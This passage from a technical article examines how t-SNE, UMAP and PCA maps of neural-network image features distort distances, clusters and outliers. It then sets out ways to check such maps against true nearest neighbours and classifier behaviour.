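where a is now the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score of a data set is the average over all its points. If all distances within clusters are 1 and all distances between clusters are 2, the score is 0.5. After we add 100 to the squared distances, it falls to about 0.015.

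They proved that for any data set with a defined silhouette score, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, another data set exists with ε times that score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero.

Bergam and colleagues call the second data set an impostor. They built one for 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank the squared distances between the cells, added 1 to each and used multidimensional scaling to find points with the resulting distances. The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor were almost indistinguishable, but a plot of the distances clearly showed that the clusters in the impostor were much less separated.

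The impostor data set keeps the order of each cell's neighbours, so a neighbour search would return the same rows for both data sets. A reader could tell them apart only by the distances printed beside the neighbours. A clean cluster on a t-SNE map is therefore better evidence that images of a class are close neighbours of each other than that a wide gap separates them from other classes.

An exact impostor with n points needs n − 1 dimensions. AlexNet's feature vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so they could form one for at most 4,097 images, too few for a map of 50,000. Noise can still produce nearly the same effect, but a trained network tends to produce features of low intrinsic dimension, which makes the extreme case less likely. The simplest check is to compute the silhouette score on the feature vectors and compare it with the score on the map.

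The same cancellation explains why maps of nearly equidistant points are unstable. Shrinking the original distances and adding a constant can make the points in any data set as close to equidistant as desired without changing the map. Every map that t-SNE can produce therefore also comes from some nearly equidistant data set. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the distances by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced very different maps.

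Many people run PCA before t-SNE to remove noise. This breaks the exact invariance, because PCA discards some of the added coordinates. In tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues could still produce similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores.

UMAP has a related invariance. Its weights depend on how much farther a neighbour is than the nearest one, so adding the same amount to every unsquared distance leaves the weights unchanged. Adding a constant to the squared distances changes the weights but keeps the order of the neighbours. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cells and the impostor, the two maps showed similar clusters in different positions. UMAP was also as unstable as t-SNE on the 200 nearly equidistant points.

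Exaggerated gaps matter most for items that belong between two groups. De Bodt and colleagues note that on maps of human genomes, t-SNE and UMAP may place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one cluster instead of between two. PCA placed people of mixed ancestry between the groups. Similarly, a photograph with features halfway between two classes could end up inside one of them on a t-SNE map, and a viewer could not tell from the map that it was borderline.

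Cluster size can also mislead, because t-SNE largely evens out the difference between tight and loose groups. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists this loss of density information among the known faults of t-SNE and UMAP, along with trajectories that do not exist in the data and exaggerated differences between clusters.

### A point in the middle and points far away

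Adding one point can change a whole t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE drew two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained visible in the PCA map. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

The added point is an extreme hub. In a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 2,000 directions, a typical point is about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the centre but about √4,000 ≈ 63 from another typical point. The point at the centre is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It takes a large share of each point's weight, which leaves less for neighbours in the same cluster. A low perplexity makes this worse. At a perplexity of 1, all the weight goes to the nearest neighbour, and Bergam and colleagues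 proved that t-SNE with the central point added then cannot distinguish certain clustered data from completely unclustered data.

On real data, they needed more than one added point to disrupt the clusters. They used a language model to convert 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers, then added 220 artificial points, each a blend of a cluster centre and ten random articles. This could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE map. UMAP reacted less than t-SNE to a single central point, but several such points could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

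Collections of photographs rarely contain deliberately placed points, and trained features have fewer of the properties that produce hubs. Still, the experiments suggest removing the strongest hubs from the reference set and redrawing the map as a simple check.

t-SNE pulls in points that lie far from all the others. Bergam and colleagues measured how far out a point lies by dividing the width of the gap between it and the rest by the diameter of the rest, or by 1 if that diameter is smaller than 1. They proved that this ratio is at most about 3.27 in any finished t-SNE map of a large data set. An image whose feature vector lies 100 diameters away from the others can therefore appear no more than about 3.3 diameters away on the map.

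t-SNE limits how far an outlier can sit from the other points on the map because it distributes a total weight of 1 from each point over the others, however distant they are. For each pair, it averages the weights in the two directions and divides by n, the number of points, to get p. The p values for an outlier's pairs therefore sum to at least 1/(2n). The sum of their q values, which measure closeness on the map, approaches zero as the outlier moves away. If the outlier is too far out, its attraction to the other points exceeds the repulsion, and the next optimisation step moves it back towards them.

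In practice the outliers ended up much closer than the limit, and their number on the map seldom exceeded 0.2. Bergam and colleagues tried t-SNE on 5,050 records of financial activity, including 50 fraudulent ones that were all outliers in the original 30 dimensions. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the legitimate ones. UMAP also pulled outliers in, and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge.

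Placing new points on an existing map can also hide unfamiliar data. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) used UMAP's method for adding new data to place uniformly distributed random points on a UMAP map of cells. The random points took on a structure similar to that of the cells. An X-ray added to a map of ImageNet features might likewise land among photos of leopards. Unfamiliar images sometimes land in empty space, as the unknown tumours did for Faust and colleagues, but the width of the gap does not measure how unfamiliar they are.

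### How many neighbours fit in a plane

Some distortions occur whichever algorithm produces the map. Suppose a leopard image has six neighbours in feature space, and no two of these six are neighbours of each other. A faithful flat map would place neighbours less than 1 cm apart and all other pairs at least 1 cm apart. The six points would then lie within 1 cm of the leopard, and any two of them would form an angle of more than 60° at the leopard's point. Six such angles add up to more than 360°, so the map cannot exist.

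Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied this problem for every possible graph of neighbours. A map preserves a graph if, for some distance r, linked points are less than r apart and unlinked points are at least r apart. Their measure of dimension, D, is the smallest whole number for which 2^D balls of half the radius can cover any ball. For a flat plane, D is 3.

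The proof counts balls:

1. Suppose one can get from any point in the graph to any other in at most L links. Each link is shorter than r on the map, so the whole map fits inside a ball of radius rL.
2. Cover the map with balls of radius r/2. Two points in the same ball are less than r apart, so they have to be neighbours. Each ball therefore contains only mutual neighbours.
3. Let G be the smallest number of groups of mutual neighbours into which one can divide the graph. The cover needs at least G balls.
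4. In a space of dimension D, (4L)^D balls are enough. Hence G ≤ (4L)^D, which gives D ≥ log G / log 4L.

In almost all graphs with n points, L is at most 2 and no group of mutual neighbours has more than 2√n members. G is then at least √n/2, so the required dimension is at least log(√n/2) / log 8. This bound grows with the logarithm of n, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for data sets of every size. If the distances of neighbours and non-neighbours are allowed to overlap somewhat, the constant changes but the bound still grows logarithmically.

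The bound is weak for collections of ordinary size. For 50,000 points it is about 2.3, and it exceeds the plane's value of 3 only above roughly a million points. It is low because it applies to every space where distance can be measured. Snoeck and colleagues proved that almost all graphs with n points need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions in ordinary Euclidean space. That rules out a flat map for most graphs with as few as 50 points, and most graphs with 50,000 points need more than 3,300 dimensions.

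However, "almost all graphs" gives equal weight to every possible pattern of links, and in a typical pattern each point is linked to about half of the others. Graphs of image features have far fewer links, often 15 or 30 per image. For graphs in which every point has the same small number of links, the required dimension still grows with n, but in Euclidean space it grows at most in proportion to log n. Real features also have much more structure than random graphs, so the theorem does not give the loss for any particular network.

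A graph is very easy to draw if its points form separate groups, with every point linked to all others in its group and to none outside it, because each group can have its own position on a line. A fully collapsed network comes close to this case when the neighbour lists cover whole classes. Its classes are easy to show as separate dots, even though a plane cannot preserve the equal distances between them.

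Structure within and across the groups makes the problem harder. Snoeck and colleagues analysed random graphs with k clusters, in which two points are linked with probability p if they share a cluster and q if they do not. For clusters of equal size, the required dimension is at least

((1 − ξ) log n + ξ log(k/2)) / log 8, where ξ = p − q + pq

If p = 1, all points in a cluster are neighbours of each other, so ξ is 1 and the bound depends only on the number of clusters. If some pairs within a cluster are not neighbours, ξ falls below 1 and the bound also depends on the number of points. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, ξ is 0.89. Requiring a clear gap between the distances of neighbours and non-neighbours makes the bound grow with log n even when p = 1, as long as some links cross between clusters.

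If a reference set contains 50 leopards, and each one's 15 nearest neighbours are all leopards, a two-dimensional map can easily show the 50 as one clump. But each leopard has only 15 of the other 49 as close neighbours, and it may be impossible to arrange the clump so that those 15 are also its nearest neighbours on the map. Snoeck and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their result with that of Arora and colleagues, which concerns the overall clusters and not the neighbourhoods within them.

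### Whether the maps are worth drawing

The sharpest dispute over t-SNE and UMAP is in single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells and map the results. Chari and Pachter argue that the distortions make these maps "counter-productive" for exploring data.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. Their measure, the Jaccard distance, is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct cells across the two lists. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, where 0.7 means that a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. Part of this loss occurred before t-SNE or UMAP, when PCA reduced the data to a few dozen dimensions, but skipping PCA often made the result worse.

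The arrangement of the cell types was also unreliable. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance, and the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data. They also picked out small groups of cells that were all equally close together or equally far apart. On the UMAP map, the close groups and the distant groups looked equally scattered.

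Such errors can lead to wrong conclusions. Chari and Pachter, for example, used two methods to merge the same two collections of pancreas cells. Both methods mixed the collections to a similar degree in the full data. On the UMAP maps, however, one method appeared to mix them well and the other hardly at all, so a researcher who relied on the maps would have wrongly concluded that one method mixed them much better.

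The best-known argument in "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" uses a neural network that fits data into any chosen outline. Chari and Pachter used it to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, then measured how well the result preserved the distances between cell types and how spread out the types are. The elephant did as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on both measures.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and cell types, using the ten nearest neighbours on three data sets.

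| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cells whose type matches that of their neighbours on the map | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Neighbour recall | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

The low neighbour recall agrees with Chari and Pachter's finding that maps lose most of the exact neighbours. But the cells that replace them are usually of the same type and nearby in the original data. This error is minor for someone who wants to see cell types but serious for someone who wants to know which particular cells are most alike.

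The cell-type labels could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, because earlier researchers had produced them by clustering the same kind of data. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose true types they knew. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

Researchers disagree about whether a two-dimensional map can be as good as the original data for recognising cell types. Chari and Pachter found that predicting a cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbours was consistently less accurate on the map. Lause and colleagues, using ten neighbours and partly different data, found similar or higher accuracy on the map, and much higher silhouette scores. They conclude that the original distances suffer from the effects of high dimension, so preserving them may not be desirable. Bergam and colleagues would call the same rise in silhouette scores an exaggeration.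 Both descriptions can be right, because removing noise common to all distances also removes the evidence of how strong that noise was.

Researchers agree more about how to use the maps. Lause and colleagues accept that maps distort distances and advise against using them for further calculations. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses on the original data. De Bodt and colleagues take the same position and add that nobody should base a definitive scientific claim on a map alone. They also point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, although sorting points into a few groups arguably distorts the data more than placing them on a plane.

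An experiment on neural networks supports the advice against running further calculations on the output of dimensionality reduction. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups in the activations of a network that decodes radio signals. Their clustering algorithm assigned no sample to any cluster when they ran it on the raw activations. When they first reduced the activations to 15 dimensions with UMAP, the algorithm sometimes assigned every sample to a cluster, but the results changed erratically with the layer and the settings. They stopped using UMAP for clustering and kept it only for visualization.

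Those pictures were still informative. They showed a continuous path rather than separate groups, ordered by the signal-to-noise ratio of the radio input. Tuononen and colleagues knew this ratio for every sample, so they could colour the points by it. The pattern made physical sense, because conventional receivers adapt gradually as the noise increases.

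## Checking a map against the true neighbours

A map shows only approximately which images lie closest to a given image in feature space, whereas a neighbour search can find them exactly. Anyone who has the feature vectors to draw a map can also run the search and count how many of the true neighbours are still neighbours on the map.

### Neighbour recall

Let N(i) be the set of image i's k nearest neighbours in feature space, and M(i) the set of its k nearest neighbours on the map. Neighbour recall is the average share of true neighbours that the map keeps:

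recall = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a leopard photograph in feature space are A, B, C, D and E, and its five nearest on the map are A, C, F, G and H. The map keeps two of the five, so the recall for this query is 0.4. For maps of cells, Chari and Pachter used the Jaccard distance, which depends on the same overlap. The two lists share two of eight distinct images, so the distance is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

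Even a map with random positions keeps some neighbours by chance, on average a share of k/(n − 1). Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, corrects for this:

corrected recall = ((n − 1) · recall − k) / (n − 1 − k)

A random map scores 0 on average and a perfect map scores 1. Correcting for chance hardly matters for ten neighbours among 60,000 images, where chance contributes less than 0.0002, but it matters a lot when the neighbourhood covers a third of the data.

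Han measured the corrected recall at k = 10 for maps of several large image collections.

| Images | Vectors | t-SNE | UMAP | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Features from a ResNet-18 | 0.199 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| Bowel tissue | Features from Phikon, a network that is not convolutional | 0.436 | 0.233 | 0.012 |
| MNIST | Pixels | 0.377 | 0.153 | 0.007 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Pixels | 0.326 | 0.113 | 0.013 |

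The CIFAR-10 row is the most relevant here because its vectors come from the last layer of a convolutional network. The t-SNE map kept about two of an image's ten true neighbours. The UMAP map kept about one neighbour for every three images, and the PCA map one for every fifty. The network learned its features by classifying ImageNet, without CIFAR-10 labels, so the figures could differ for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

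UMAP's lower recall is consistent with its stronger attraction between neighbours. Böhm and colleagues imitated UMAP by multiplying t-SNE's attraction by four. On 60,000 MNIST digits, this change reduced the recall of Han's maps from 0.370 to 0.100, close to UMAP's 0.110. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) also varied the balance between attraction and repulsion. Recall was low at both extremes, and usually lower at UMAP's setting than at the best one.

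Recall also depends on the size of the reference set. PCA scored 0.007 on all 70,000 MNIST digits but 0.040 on random subsets of 5,000, because the ten nearest of 5,000 digits form a much coarser neighbourhood. Recall scores are therefore only comparable between maps of the same images, with the same k.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Recall does not distinguish small errors from large ones. In the leopard example, F, G and H could be the sixth, seventh and eighth nearest images in feature space, in which case the map is almost right, or they could be far down the list.

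Trustworthiness takes this into account. As *Hierarchical Nearest Neighbor Graph Embedding for Efficient Dimensionality Reduction* (2022) explains, each neighbour on the map incurs a penalty equal to the number of places by which its true rank exceeds k:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i,j) − k)

The inner sum runs over the false neighbours of image i, the images that are among its k nearest on the map but not in feature space. The term r(i,j) is the rank of image j by distance from i in feature space, with the nearest ranked 1. The fraction in front scales the sum so that the largest possible penalty gives a score of 0.

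With 101 images and k = 5, the largest penalty for a single query is 5 · (202 − 15 − 1) / 2 = 465, so two maps with the same recall can have very different scores.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True ranks of the three false neighbours | 6, 7, 8 | 40, 60, 90 |
| Recall | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Penalty | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 35 + 55 + 85 = 175 |
| Trustworthiness for this query | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Continuity, the reverse measure, has the same formula, but the inner sum runs over the true neighbours that are missing from the query's nearest neighbours on the map, and the ranks are those on the map. If B, D and E are the 9th, 12th and 60th nearest points on the map, the penalty is 4 + 7 + 55 = 66 and the continuity for this query is 0.86.

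Trustworthiness and continuity detect different faults. If a map splits a cluster in two, most images still have true neighbours around them, so trustworthiness stays high, but continuity falls because images near the split are separated from some of their true neighbours. If a map places one cluster on top of another, trustworthiness falls because images that are not true neighbours now appear close together. PCA is prone to the second fault because it ignores differences in the directions it discards.

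Trustworthiness can be high even when recall is very low. *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (2020) reports trustworthiness scores of 0.99 for t-SNE, 0.98 for UMAP and 0.91 for PCA on two-dimensional maps of Fashion-MNIST. In Han's separate experiment on the same dataset, PCA kept about 1% of the true neighbours.

These results are compatible because the penalty is relative to the worst possible map. A random map scores about 0.5. In a set of 60,000 images, a score of 0.91 means that the neighbours on the map rank, on average, about 5,400 places too far down the true list. If the set has ten classes of 6,000 images each, such a neighbour can still belong to the query's class. A trustworthiness of 0.91 may therefore be good enough for seeing the classes, but it gives almost no information about which individual images are most alike.

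van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, also point out that both scores depend on k, and that it is unclear whether k should match the perplexity in t-SNE or the number of neighbours in UMAP. De Bodt and colleagues add a more general difficulty. Nobody usually knows the best score that any flat map of a given data set could reach, so the scores can rank several maps but can't tell whether the best of them is good enough.

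### What the scores leave out

Recall, trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of the distances. Han proves that the corrected recall stays the same if distances in feature space are stretched in any way that preserves their order. A given map therefore gets the same three scores whether it is checked against the real data or against an impostor data set like that of Bergam and colleagues, which has the same neighbour order but much weaker clusters. The scores can't show how strong the clusters are, and neither can a row of neighbours without distances.

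An average score can also hide large differences between regions of the map. For 1,233 tiles of tumour tissue from a smaller bowel collection, Han counted how many of each tile's ten true neighbours each map kept. UMAP kept 4.1 on average, but only 41% of the tiles kept at least five. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) addresses this problem with an interactive tool that shows how well a t-SNE map preserves neighbourhoods in a region the user selects. A simpler option is to compute the recall for each image and colour its point accordingly. A cluster whose points all have low recall deserves less trust than one whose points keep most of their neighbours.

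The size of the neighbourhood, k, should match the question. The ten nearest neighbours reveal little about whether a class of 500 images stays together on the map. Han tested this on 33 subtypes of brain cell by setting k to the size of each cell's subtype. This version of recall had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the share of a subtype that the map lost, compared with −0.51 for recall at k = 10.

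None of these scores uses class labels, so they can't explain why a map fails to show an expected class. Van der Hoorn and colleagues check the neighbour weights that t-SNE and UMAP compute before they place any points. The precision of an image is

precision = (weight given to images of the same class) / (total weight)

If a leopard image's neighbour weights total 0.8 for other leopards and 0.2 for jaguars, its precision is 0.8. When precision is high throughout the class but the map still scatters the leopards, the layout is the problem, and another run may fix it. The layout can't be expected to separate the two species if precision is low, because the weights already mix them. Choosing fewer neighbours usually raises precision, but it can also leave a class with too few links to stay in one cluster. Van der Hoorn and colleagues therefore pair precision with a second measure, which checks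 how much of its own class each image is linked to.

### Repeating the map

A pattern that disappears when one redraws the map is probably an accident of the layout. The easiest test is to change the random seed. Han drew three t-SNE maps of 60,000 MNIST digits at each setting, one from a PCA start and two from random positions. At a perplexity of 30, the corrected recall at k = 10 had a standard deviation of only 0.0005.

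Han also computed a large-scale score, which averages the corrected recall over neighbourhoods that contain 30% to 50% of the data. Its standard deviation was 0.038, or 84 times as large. The map was therefore about equally good at keeping close neighbours in each run, but the arrangement of the larger groups changed. The runs may still have kept different close neighbours, since two maps can each keep 37% of them without keeping the same ones.

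Changing the map's settings is a separate test. When Han raised the perplexity from 30 to 500, recall fell from 0.370 to 0.180 and the large-scale score rose from 0.218 to 0.269. A subgroup that appears at a perplexity of 30 and vanishes at 500 may still be real, because the higher setting loses fine detail. It is more doubtful if it vanishes when the perplexity changes slightly in either direction.

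Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, used many more repetitions, running UMAP with its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 data sets. To compare two maps, they shifted, rotated and scaled one to fit the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. Some data sets gave nearly the same map every time, but for others the maps varied so much that two analysts with the same data and settings could have counted different numbers of clusters.

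They propose replacing the single map with one that puts each point at its median position across all the aligned runs. The median map did about as well as an individual run on most quality scores, but worse on the neighbourhood hit, which Rauber and colleagues used to compare layers. They also tried several ways of showing the variation, such as drawing an ellipse around each point to mark where it landed in different runs. A large ellipse means that the point's position varies widely between runs, so its position in any one run means little. They have not yet tested which of these displays helps people most.

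A pattern can appear in every run of UMAP and still be false. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP 1,000 times on points from a single round Gaussian cloud, which has no clusters. The maps hardly changed between runs, and all showed the same denser and sparser patches. These patches came from random irregularities in the sample, which was the same for every run. Redrawing the map from slightly different data is a better test. Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run reduced the false patches with little effect on the quality scores. More noise, or leaving out part of the data, made the maps worse at showing close neighbours but often better at showing large-scale structure.

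PCA needs this kind of test too. It always produces the same map from the same images, but a new sample can change the map considerably if the second and third directions have similar variance. In the full MNIST collection, these two variances differ by only 8%. When Han fitted PCA to 40 random subsets of 5,000 digits, the second axis turned by more than 60 degrees in ten of them. The axes could be even less stable for last-layer features, because neural collapse gives the class means nearly equal variance in many directions. Han suggests refitting PCA on ten random halves of the data and checking that the axes hardly move.

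Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, applied similar tests to many interpretation methods, including PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. They found that popular methods were often unstable and that none was consistently the most stable. They also found no link between a model's predictive accuracy and the stability of its interpretations. They tested tabular data, not images, but the result is a reason not to assume that an accurate network will produce a reliable map.

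### Which method suits which question

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis that used dimensionality reduction. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

Jeon and colleagues sorted the uses of the maps into seven tasks and compared them with earlier evidence on what each method preserves. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling for judging distances between points or clusters, class separation and cluster density. By this standard, researchers usually chose a suitable method when looking for neighbours or clusters, but did so much less often when judging distances or density. The standard is rough because it ignores each method's settings,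 which nearly all the papers left out.

For last-layer features, the advice needs some changes, and a direct neighbour search is often better than any map.

| Question | Nearest neighbours | t-SNE or UMAP map | PCA map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this image like its class? | Best choice, if shown with labels and distances | Rough guide; may place a borderline image inside a cluster | Weak if two components explain little variance |
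| Does a class have subgroups? | Easy to miss | Best for a first look | Shows only those along the main directions |
| Which classes are confused? | Count each class's neighbours from other classes | Shows mixing but exaggerates gaps | Overlap may come from the projection |
| How far apart are the classes? | Not visible in the rows; measure distances between class means | Unsuitable | Usable if it explains most of the variance |
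| Which images are outliers? | Look for large distances to the nearest neighbours | Shows some but pulls distant ones in | Shows those along the main directions |
| Which images are duplicates? | Best choice; check the closest pairs by eye | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Which labels may be wrong? | Best choice, with features from early in training | Look for a point of one colour among another | Weak |

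PCA's advantage for distances is less certain for image features than the general advice suggests. On the CIFAR-10 features, Han's large-scale score was 0.327 for PCA, 0.328 for UMAP and 0.297 for t-SNE. If the neighbourhood is half of the data, a score of 0.33 means that the map correctly shows whether another image is in the nearer or the farther half about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. All three maps are therefore poor guides to large distances in this data set. With many fully collapsed classes, PCA would do badly too. It is safer to compute the distances between class means from the full vectors and print them in a table.

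The evidence on outliers seems contradictory. Jeon and colleagues rely on a user experiment in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, while Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE mixed fraudulent financial records with legitimate ones. This may be because the tasks differ. A map can help a viewer decide whether a point belongs to a nearby cluster, but a t-SNE map can't show that an image is extremely far from everything else. To detect that, one can measure the distance from the image to its tenth nearest neighbour in feature space.

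Duplicates are hard to identify on a t-SNE or UMAP map because both methods adjust to the local density. Two copies of a photograph can appear no closer together than two similar photographs, even though the copies' feature vectors are much closer.

### From a group on the map to a finding

The two methods work best in sequence, first the map to find a possible group, then the full feature vectors to test it. If the leopards form two islands on a t-SNE map, the first step is to redraw the map with other seeds and settings and with a little noise added. If the islands remain, one can look at the photographs in each. de Bodt and colleagues also recommend colouring the points by information not used to draw the map, such as where and when each sample was collected, which can reveal that a group differs only in its source. If neither the source nor the date explains the islands, the photographs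 might show that one contains leopards in trees and the other leopards on the ground.

The next step is to test this idea on images that were not on the map. Reusing the same images is risky because t-SNE draws its islands from the neighbour lists, so images that share an island will tend to be each other's neighbours even if the island came from random irregularities in the sample. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviews 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and reports that researchers often used maps both to confirm what they expected and to look for new patterns, and that misinterpretation was common.

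Suppose someone collects 200 new leopard photographs and, without looking at the features, marks 60 of them as showing a leopard in a tree. If the features were unrelated to whether the leopard was in a tree, about 30% of the neighbours of a tree photograph would also be tree photographs (59 of the other 199). A share of 70% would be good evidence that the features separate the two kinds of photograph, though the cause could be green leaves rather than the tree or the animal's pose.

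The distances then measure how large the difference is. If two tree photographs are 9.8 apart on average, and a tree photograph and a ground photograph are 10.0 apart, the silhouette score for the tree photographs is only about 0.02. The subgroups would be real, but much closer together than two separate islands on a t-SNE map suggest.

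## From similar features to the network's decision

Even if the new photographs confirm that the last-layer features separate leopards in trees from leopards on the ground, that difference may have nothing to do with why the network classifies either photograph as a leopard. Only some differences between feature vectors affect the linear classifier's output, and neither a neighbour search nor a map shows which ones do.

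### Directions the classifier ignores

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the rows of W for classes i and j, then

zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + bᵢ − bⱼ

Adding a vector v to h changes this difference by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · v. If v is at right angles to the weight difference for every pair of classes, all the probabilities stay the same, however long v is.

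We can count the directions that matter by using the first class as a reference, since

wᵢ − wⱼ = (wᵢ − w₁) − (wⱼ − w₁)

Every weight difference is therefore a combination of the C − 1 differences from w₁, so the weight differences span at most C − 1 directions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at most 999 directions can affect its probabilities and at least 1,049 have no effect. In a ten-class network with 512 features, at least 503 directions have no effect. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) treats having more features than classes as the normal case.

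Differences along the ignored directions count fully toward the distance. For example, suppose h has three coordinates, b is zero, and the rows of W are (1, 0, 0) for "leopard" and (0, 1, 0) for "jaguar". The weight difference is (1, −1, 0). The query is a leopard image with h = (2, 1, 0).

| Image | Feature vector | Distance from query | Leopard logit minus jaguar logit | Probability of "leopard" |
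|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| A | (1.4, 1.6, 0) | 0.85 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| B | (3, 2, 0) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.73 |
| C | (2, 1, 3) | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |

Image A is the query's nearest neighbour, but the network classifies it as a jaguar. Image C is more than three times as far from the query as A, but has the same logits as the query. Image B differs from the query only in the two coordinates with nonzero weights, but both logits rise by 1, so the probabilities stay the same. Features can therefore change along coordinates that the classifier uses without changing the probabilities.

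Very close neighbours do have to share the query's predicted class. The distance from h to the boundary between classes i and j is

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

For the query, this distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The network also classifies any image closer than that as a leopard, while image A, at 0.85, can fall on the other side of the boundary. With more than two classes, the limit is the distance to the nearest boundary with any other class. Printing this number beside a row of neighbours would show which of them could have received a different label.

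### How much of the distance has no effect

If feature vectors varied equally in every direction, the ignored directions would contribute about 51% of the average squared distance in the ResNet-50 and 98% in the ten-class network. Real features vary unequally, and neural collapse is a reason to expect a much smaller share. In a fully collapsed network, the class means differ only along the weight differences, so all the distance between training images lies in directions the classifier uses.

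This reply works well for a network trained for a long time on an easy task, but it is weaker for ImageNet networks, which keep much of their spread within classes, and for images outside the training set. The loss also does not directly shrink the ignored part. Its gradient with respect to h is Wᵀ(p − e), where p holds the predicted probabilities and e has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The entries of p − e add up to zero, so the gradient is a combination of weight differences and has no component in the ignored directions. Any shrinkage there must happen indirectly, for example through a penalty on large weights.

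One can measure the ignored part by projecting every feature vector onto the span of the weight differences and repeating the neighbour search. If the nearest neighbours change, the original ones depended partly on feature differences that have no effect on the output.

For ImageNet, the projected distance can still include up to 999 directions, whereas the choice between "leopard" and "jaguar" depends on just one. Two leopard photographs may be far apart because one has a higher logit for "container ship", even if the "leopard" logit exceeds the "jaguar" logit by the same amount in both.

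### Neighbours share many properties at once

Projection also can't show which part of the photograph produced the features. A row of neighbours showing leopards on yellow grass looks the same whether the network relied on the spotted coat, the outline or the grass. Telling these apart requires images in which they occur separately.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made such images to find out whether networks recognise objects by shape or texture. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But the networks might have done worse simply because these images look so unlike photographs.

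They therefore used style transfer, which redraws one image with the texture of another, to produce 1,280 "cue-conflict" images. One has the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The scores count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
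| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

AlexNet's features retrieve elephants in different poses, which could be because the network has learned the shape of an elephant or because elephants have similar skin in every pose. The second explanation is plausible because AlexNet classified images by texture more often than by shape when the two conflicted.

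Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with each photograph's texture replaced by the style of a random painting. Its share of shape decisions was 81%, compared with 22% for the network trained on the original photographs. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images rather than the architecture.

A network can also represent a property that has little influence on its decisions. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained new linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture of cue-conflict images from a network's internal activations. Using the last convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, the classifiers identified shape for 66.2% of the images and texture for 80.9%, where chance was 6.25%. For AlexNet, shape was easier to identify than texture,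 at 77.9% against 65.6%. Accuracy for shape fell between the last convolutional layers and the last-layer feature vector, but stayed above chance.

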